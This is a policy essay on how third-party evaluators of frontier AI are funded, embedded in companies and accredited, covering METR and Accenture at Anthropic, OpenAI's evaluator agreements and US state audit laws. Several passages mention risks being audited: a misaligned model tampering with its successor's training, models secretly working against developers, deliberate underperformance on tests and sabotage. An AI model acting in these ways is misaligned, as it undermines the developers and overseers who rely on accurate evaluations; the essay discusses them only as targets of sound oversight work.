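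Verifiers would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met its technical and security requirements. It would pay the verifier for reaching agreed milestones, such as completing the data collection. It would pay nothing extra for a favorable result, or for finding more failures, since that could encourage auditors to exaggerate.

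The fees need not be large by the industry's standards. If ten developers each had two audits a year at $1 million apiece, and a second team repeated a fifth of them at the same price, the total would be $24 million. If every audit involved the kind of two-month investigation that METR describes, the total would be more than $240 million, although much of that might be computing credits that the developers could supply.

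The harder problem is that nearly everything in the plan would be new. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies the plan relies on don't yet exist or have no mandate for this work. The precedents are also less similar to the plan than they look. The PCAOB collects compulsory fees from US public companies, but the fees pay for supervising auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own audit firm. American drug companies pay fees toward the government's review of their clinical trials, but the reviewer is a single public agency that can keep a drug off the market. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

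The plan could also borrow more from Gujarat. It sets aside money for repeating evaluations, but releases it when there is documented evidence of risk. The oversight body would also review a random selection of engagements, which is closer to a backcheck, though a review can miss what a fresh test would find. The simplest improvement would be to repeat a fixed share of tests at random and pay verifiers more when the second result agrees with the first. For judgements that a second team can't simply repeat, such as whether a safety case is persuasive, a bonus for agreement would be a mistake because it would reward verifiers for guessing the conventional answer.

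**Reviews ordered by a regulator** already exist in British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". This needs no new fund and works well when the regulator has a specific concern. But the authority sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer, which restores some of the reviewer's incentive to please the firm. If the regulator makes the appointment, the reviewer has a reason to please the regulator instead and may find too many faults. A regulator would also need enough expertise to know when to order a review of an AI system and whom to appoint.

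**Insurers** have more reason than most payers to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. For example, an insurer would want accurate information about a hiring program that might lead to discrimination claims. In a catastrophe, though, an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, so it has no financial stake in harm beyond that, much as an auditor has none in harm beyond its maximum liability. Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require explicit coverage when they buy from frontier companies. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, whose business is insuring AI.

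A **trust** can protect a reviewer from retaliation by the company it reviews for as long as the money lasts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board for six years, or about $22 million a year. The Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before one ends, which gives members who criticize Meta real protection against being fired. But Meta has to top up the trust from time to time, and a reviewer nearing the end of a funding period may start to think about the next one. Several AI companies could contribute to the same trust so that no single company could cut off its funding, though they could still all agree to stop contributing.

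Brands that sign the garment industry's International Accord on workplace safety contribute on a sliding scale to a common secretariat and to safety programs in particular countries. Joining is voluntary. If a similar arrangement for AI were also voluntary, the companies most in need of an audit might be the least likely to join.

**Philanthropy** currently supports much of the independent work on frontier models, and its main advantage is that it requires no new law. METR draws on many individuals, foundations and pooled funds, which limits the influence of any one donor. But donors still influence which questions get attention, and those who care most about catastrophic risks have no special reason to pay for audits of résumé screeners. Donors also can't give an evaluator the right to enter a company.

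**Public funding** can support work that neither donors nor companies want to pay for. METR receives some money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. A government can also split the cost with industry while keeping both from influencing the results. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and independent committees evaluate its projects. But salary caps make it hard for public bodies to hire people whom AI companies also want, and a government that is eager for its country's AI companies to succeed may not be a neutral client.

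Companies and auditors can reduce bias even while the audited company pays. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms of engagement that make it harder for companies to shop around, and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry. A company could also hire its auditor for a fixed three-year term that it can't cancel because of an unfavorable finding, and pay each year's fee before the work begins. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required payment up front. Paying up front stops a client from withholding the fee over a bad result, but the client can still switch auditors when the contract ends.

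Assigned auditors would be easiest to try in hiring software. There are many vendors, the tests are cheap and repeatable, and a city could assign auditors to a random half of the vendors and compare the results with the other half. In frontier AI, there may be only two or three organizations able to do a given evaluation, so choosing one at random wouldn't change much. Guaranteeing those few access and a computing budget, and having another team repeat some of their tests, would probably do more good.

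## How independent are the evaluators working inside AI companies?

Guaranteed access would let an evaluator see more of a company, but it would also bring the evaluator closer to the people under examination. An outsider who works in a developer's office for months can learn things that no set of test prompts would reveal, and may also make friends there. Accountants know this problem well. Their international ethics code divides the pressures on an auditor's judgment into five threats:

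- **Self-interest:** the auditor stands to gain or lose from the finding, for example because the client might buy other services.
- **Self-review:** the auditor has to judge something the auditor helped to make.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor promotes the client or its products, which makes it awkward to criticize them.
- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic or too trusting.
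- **Intimidation:** somebody puts pressure on the auditor, for example by threatening to end the engagement.

An accountant who faces one of these threats must reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. The code doesn't bind most AI evaluators, but it helps explain why two evaluators of the same company can both be called independent yet have quite different weaknesses.

### How outside evaluators got desks

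In a passage that Gyges quotes from the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents and examine how a company trains its models, as well as the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank's offices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

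Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also posted in support. By the end of the month, six companies had promised in the White House accord to partner with outside auditors. Anthropic then chose Accenture as an evaluator, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

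Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer's staff may use a model long before then, and a misaligned model could already have done serious damage, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo cites a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which it says arose much too early in development for a test of the final version to catch. The argument about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it sells this kind of work.

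### METR's position at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

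METR takes no money from AI companies but relies on free computing credits from them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one.

Personal ties are a bigger problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules. The disclosure doesn't specify how many staff have these ties or whether any of them review their friends' work. METR could deal with much of this by keeping those people off the relevant reviews and publishing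 the number of recusals. It couldn't rotate its staff as freely as a large accounting firm, because it lists only 27 technical staff outside its leadership.

The self-review threat has two sources. First, METR developed an early version of the policies that tie a developer's safeguards to a model's measured abilities, and it notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. When METR reviews a risk report written under such a policy, it is partly testing its own idea. Second, METR's reviews change the documents under review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that an earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. The revisions presumably improved the report, but someone who read only the final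 review would think the company's first attempt was better than it was.

METR found a good remedy for this when it later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. In May 2026, it published two versions of its review, one of the report as Anthropic had submitted it and one that took into account the changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR told readers to refer to the original. Other auditors could easily do the same.

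Advocacy and intimidation are harder to see from outside. METR has argued for years that developers should give outsiders access, though it doesn't sell Anthropic's products. A quarrel that ended METR's first embedded arrangement would set back the cause of outside access, and METR's staff could be aware of this without any threat from Anthropic.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

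A team from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. By comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a dedicated practice with its own teams and sales effort built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in what Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned to design products together for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest jointly in a center inside Accenture to develop more.

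This creates a self-interest threat. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were poor, its colleagues in the Business Group would have to explain the report to the clients they were trying to sign up. Accenture also faces an advocacy threat because it publicly recommends the product it evaluates. A self-review threat could arise if Faculty examined a safeguard or application that other Accenture staff had helped design.

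The accountants' ethics code forbids an audit firm from having a close business relationship with an audit client, such as jointly marketing products, unless the relationship is insignificant to both. A practice with 30,000 trained staff could hardly count as insignificant, so an accounting firm in Accenture's position would have to give up either the audit or the partnership.

Accenture has some advantages, though. It can hire and train far more people than METR can, and it has many other clients who would care if it signed a misleading report. A second team with no stake in Claude's sales could repeat many of Accenture's tests. But Accenture's opinions on matters that nobody can check by rerunning a test, such as whether Anthropic's overall safety argument is convincing, deserve less weight while the commercial partnership lasts.

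### What METR found before it moved in

METR's published work gives some evidence of how it behaves under pressure. Its terms have varied a good deal, and they have generally improved.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR tested the model and used another AI system to search its written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that METR couldn't check but that could make its results misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. Sato, a member of METR's staff, later said that the redactions covered details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none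 of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't verify OpenAI's checklist answers or METR's account of the redactions.

Two months later, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in its report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. METR saw the report with and without the redactions. It judged that they covered what Anthropic said they covered, that the stated reasons were fair, and that the only redactions material to its assessment were appropriate. This review is valuable because ordinary readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models was very low, although it thought Anthropic had been overconfident about detecting some kinds of misaligned reasoning.

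The review of May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Since the model had outgrown most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with it:

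- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Every respondent could have thought the chance was 45%, and the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers.
- Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk. Such a procedure can only move the total in one direction.
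- One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help to rule the capability in or out, and a heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low. METR had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is a respectable way to reach a conclusion, but in an ordinary audit, a claim without enough evidence doesn't pass just because the auditor knows it is true.

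Anthropic had the right to veto that review but didn't use it, and made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Such an announcement makes a veto much less dangerous than a secret one, but METR's staff still wrote knowing that the company could stop them. METR said at the time that it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future, and it obtained roughly that in October.

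Anthropic kept more control over the short summaries that METR writes for new models. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. It relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, which Anthropic published in its document about the model. METR disclosed all of this, but a text that the client can edit and publishes itself is closer to a joint statement than to an auditor's report.

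Anthropic also had veto and redaction rights over the October review of its claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, under terms agreed before METR had employee-like access. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

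After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic let the review appear without redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed when Anthropic reviewed their work. Because the reviewers made this criticism and Anthropic allowed its publication, the company probably wasn't controlling their judgments or determined to control what the public heard.

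### A conclusion without its evidence

The next assessment was less transparent. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, so METR could estimate how much the company's research had sped up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

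Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. Estimates from benchmarks alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions, so the estimate of about twice relied heavily on other evidence.

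According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was protecting details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, and had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

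That right matters a great deal. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six worrying and four reassuring, and the company removes the six. Readers who aren't told about the removal would see a reassuring report. If the evaluator can keep its conclusion and say that six important items are missing, readers at least know that the visible evidence is a poor guide. But they can't check whether the evaluator weighed the missing items correctly, so they have to trust its judgment much as they would an accountant's opinion. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

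Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This argument has some merit, since publishing such details could make matters worse if AI development is already going too fast. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

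Anthropic decides what to redact, and it has both commercial and safety reasons to redact. The same assessment gives an example of what readers may lose. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Brinsa reports that METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had some excuse for its wording, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public statement, though accurate, gave the wrong impression, and only someone with the private version could have known that.

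A neutral person with a security clearance from the company could settle disputes over redactions, as judges sometimes do when a party to a lawsuit claims that a document is secret. Redactions could also expire, because a training method that is valuable in November may be common knowledge by the following summer, leaving no commercial reason to hide the evidence.

### OpenAI's agreements and its dismissals

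OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The agreements are for particular investigations and, as Mowshowitz points out, fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Choosing the largest run is a good rule because it prevents OpenAI from offering the one that went best, but METR will learn less about the others. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information,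 but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down so much money suggests some independence of mind, but an evaluator whose client may make another offer faces an unusually large self-interest threat.

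Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If there are no logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it also gives the company the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, which are often the reason for talking to employees.

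Employees may already have had reason to be careful. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

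Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to punish people who mishandle secrets, and an evaluator's good intentions don't give employees permission to tell it everything. But the dismissals could intimidate other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct, because someone deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question is unlikely to know exactly what the three did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a list of what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for a good-faith answer to an approved evaluator.

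### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that would apply at any company. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions. They are a fair test of Anthropic's two main arrangements:

| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
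|---|---|---|
| **Independence:** no ownership or control by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings, full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts | Mostly met. METR takes no company money and discloses its social ties, but Anthropic can require redactions | Not met, because the two companies develop and sell products together |
| **Different viewpoints:** several organizations with relevant expertise, free to report disagreements | Largely met. Anthropic uses other evaluators, and METR reported disagreement within its own team | Accenture adds to the range of evaluators, but not to the number without commercial ties |
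| **Transparency:** disclosure of methods, findings, access and terms; direct contact with the board; redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons | Partly met. The categories are set in advance, but Anthropic decides what fits them | Unsettled. Anthropic conceded that there was no standard for how embedded evaluators should report |
| **Protection from retaliation:** safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering finding | Donors protect METR's funding, but not its access | A harsh report could put a much larger business relationship at risk |
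| **Access:** the same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff who do comparable work, and candid private conversations | Close to met for the six-person team | Unsettled, for lack of a standard on what evaluators should see |

By this test, METR's arrangement is much more independent than the other. Its main weakness is transparency. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, security, privacy, customers and public safety, which would cover much of what Anthropic has removed. But it calls for them to be temporary, and EconoTimes gives no date when Anthropic's would end. Contact with the board would also help, because directors could read evidence that the public can't see and ask management about it.

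The condition on retaliation protects evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them, a gap that the OpenAI dispute makes obvious. An evaluator with secure funding and a guaranteed desk will still learn little if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly.

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which defines terms for evaluations so that evaluators don't have to negotiate everything from scratch with each company. The letter cites it as an example of how to turn conditions like these into a standard, and lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among those that have begun to adopt it. A common standard is useful mainly because it gives evaluators more bargaining power. A company that wants to remove a clause has to ask for an exception, which the evaluator can disclose.

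Many of the signatories run or work for organizations that do evaluations, including Transluce, SecureBio, METR and AVERI. They would benefit if companies had to embed evaluators, and the rule against other significant business would exclude competitors such as Accenture. This doesn't make the rule wrong, since accountants adopted a similar one for good reasons. The list also includes academics with less to gain, such as Arvind Narayanan and Stuart Russell. Still, people who aren't evaluators should also help write these rules.

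### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Gyges says METR isn't a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it isn't independent enough, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges thinks the idea that it could be one is so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

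The objection about independence seems overstated. METR's social ties are a real conflict of interest, and METR should do more than disclose them. But its reviews criticized Anthropic's survey, monitoring and public description of its progress when Anthropic could veto or redact those reviews. METR also publishes the terms of its reviews in more detail than most of the accounting firms and hiring-software auditors.

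The staffing objection is stronger. Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team would require far more than six people at a company of Anthropic's size. METR has also taken on work at OpenAI. It has acknowledged gaps in its expertise, such as in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons, and didn't investigate Anthropic's claims about research in those fields. SecureBio may fill some of the biological gap. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that access isn't enough without the right expertise and repeatable methods.

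Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its behavior, and the bank can't dismiss the supervisor. Anthropic can dismiss METR, which has no power to give it orders. METR can publish alarming findings, which would embarrass the company, but publication works only if somebody with power reads the report and acts. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore describes where the evaluators work more accurately than what they can do.

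Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help competitors or criminals. It wants evaluators to close the gap between what it and outsiders know about its systems, and to share reasoned conclusions with the public. This aim is more modest than supervision, and METR can plausibly achieve much of it. Anthropic also plans to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. A government could give evaluators a right of entry that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

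METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk in October 2025, in May 2026, and twice in the autumn of 2026. The risk may well have been low each time, so this isn't evidence of bias. But it means nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a valuable model is too dangerous to use. Anthropic controls both the redactions and METR's access.

It would be sensible to prepare for that case now. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could examine the same redacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but readers would no longer have to rely on one organization's judgment of evidence they can't see.

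## Who would accredit AI auditors, and what would accreditation prove?

At present, the audited company usually decides who is fit to be that second evaluator. In older fields, such as laboratory testing, a separate body has often already checked the candidates' competence and impartiality. Several governments want something similar for AI, but their laws differ on who should do the checking and what it should cover.

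### A chain of checkers

Suppose a company that makes a chatbot wants a certificate showing that it manages its AI work responsibly. Four parties are involved besides the company:

1. A standards organization writes the requirements. In this case they are in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023.
2. A certification body, usually a private firm, compares the company's practices with the standard and issues the certificate.
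3. An accreditation body checks the certification body. Its assessors read the certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and can suspend it. UKAS does this in Britain and ANAB in the United States.
4. Other countries' accreditation bodies evaluate the accreditation body under international agreements. In the EU, each member state also appoints a single national accreditation body and answers for it.

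Each party mainly checks the one before it. The accreditation body checks whether the certifier has qualified staff and follows its procedures, but it doesn't repeat the audit or test the chatbot.

Accreditation is easy to confuse with other kinds of approval:

- **Accreditation** vouches for an organization's competence and impartiality. Other firms can often do the same work without it, though customers may refuse their certificates.
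- A **license** is legal permission, so working without one is an offense.
- **Registration** puts a name and some details on a public list. It helps people trace an auditor and complain, but doesn't show that the auditor is any good.
- **Personal certification** shows that an individual has passed an exam or met some other requirement. For example, one well-known privacy credential requires renewal every two years. A firm full of certified people can still have a conflict of interest.

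American laws on independent verification organizations (IVOs) often use the term "designation". Designation is closer to accreditation if firms without it may do the same work, and closer to a license if they may not.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, and correct problems. The company decides which of its activities to include and how much risk it will accept. The standard also lists possible controls, and the company must justify leaving any out.

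A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. That standard forbids certifiers to sell consultancy on such systems and requires that people who did not do the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules specific to AI, including what an audit team must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs, since a certifier could otherwise win business by sending one person for one day.

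But the certificate still doesn't show whether a model is safe. Suppose the company's policy is to test each chatbot on 1,000 harmful prompts before release, investigate the failures and have a senior manager approve the result. The certifier would ask for the test log, the investigation and the signature. If the chatbot refused only 900 prompts and the manager approved it for a documented reason, the company could well keep its certificate. If it refused all 1,000 but nobody had recorded who approved the release, the certifier could report a fault.

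The certificate has some value, because a company that never investigates failures is likely to repeat them. A company's habits also change more slowly than its models, so a finding about them may stay accurate after several releases. A buyer could reasonably ask for the certificate as well as test results, but not instead of them.

No comparable system exists for the people who test models. Kalkar and colleagues write that no criteria or institutions exist for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators.

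### What the American laws require

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who approves the auditor | Are audits compulsory? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
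| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026 | The same agency registers auditors | No, but unregistered auditors can't do covered audits | Registry and ban from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | No | IVO section in force from October 2027; pilot ends March 2031 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | None unless Congress passes it |
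| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, licenses IVOs | The draft outlines audits every six months for frontier models | None unless Congress passes it |

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer that fails to get the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

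The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no agency checks this before the audit begins. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The first auditors will have to interpret this requirement themselves, and the attorney general could dispute their interpretation only later, in court.

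The Illinois auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, which requires the developer, among other things, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer sets the framework's risk thresholds, so a developer that set lax thresholds could get a clean report by following them. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the results, which is more than most current evaluators promise.

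California passed two laws that work together. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The statute sets a 2028 deadline for the agency's rules, so the first designation could come later. Kalkar and colleagues instead describe 2028 as the deadline for IVOs to obtain their designation.

Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency has to judge whether these are good enough. Working groups that must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help it. A designated IVO must report each year on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding, but needn't include what its audits found.

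The original bill was much more ambitious. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. The final law provides for designated experts, but they do not certify models, and an audit under it is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit.

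The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Voluntary tests of what a model can do would probably fall outside it. An auditor registers by supplying contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds, and a procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for its claims of accuracy. The law has features of both registration and licensing, because auditors must register before they can do the work but don't have to pass an exam or otherwise prove they can do it well.

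AB 1405 is stricter about what auditors must report. They have to list anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. Few of the disclaimers in earlier AI audits gave this information. But auditors owe the report to the client, so the public may never see it.

Connecticut is trying a small pilot. In a Fathom press release, Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield says that under this model the government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies volunteer because verification brings benefits. A research institute must also evaluate the program and make recommendations, according to an analysis published by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). This is sensible because nobody knows yet whether the model works. BABL AI says the pilot starts in July 2027, but that date comes from a separate act, and HB 5222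 replaced that act's provisions on IVOs.

Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has commissioned a study of IVOs. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary license that the state could revoke if an IVO's methods became obsolete, which is a useful condition in a field that changes quickly.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would also have CAISI develop AI evaluation standards for licensed IVOs to apply. But MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation remained stalled, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

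Anthropic has proposed letting evaluators work without a license. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

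Licensing evaluators would take years to set up, could exclude capable newcomers, and could let a hostile administration punish evaluators whose findings it disliked. Without a license requirement, however, developers could pick a lenient evaluator. If the government could act only on proof of imminent catastrophe, a merely careless evaluation would also have few consequences.

### Three meanings of independence

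All three state laws with a published definition require independence, but they would treat Anthropic's two main evaluators differently.

Illinois forbids an AI developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other but doesn't define "financial interest." Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic, might qualify to audit it if the term means only owning shares, but probably wouldn't if it includes shared commercial ventures. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it should qualify unless free computing credits count as a financial interest.

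AB 1405 is broader. It bars auditors from an engagement if their financial or other ties to the client seem likely to compromise their judgment. Accenture would struggle to meet this test, and METR might have to keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off the audit. The law also forbids auditors from reviewing their own work.

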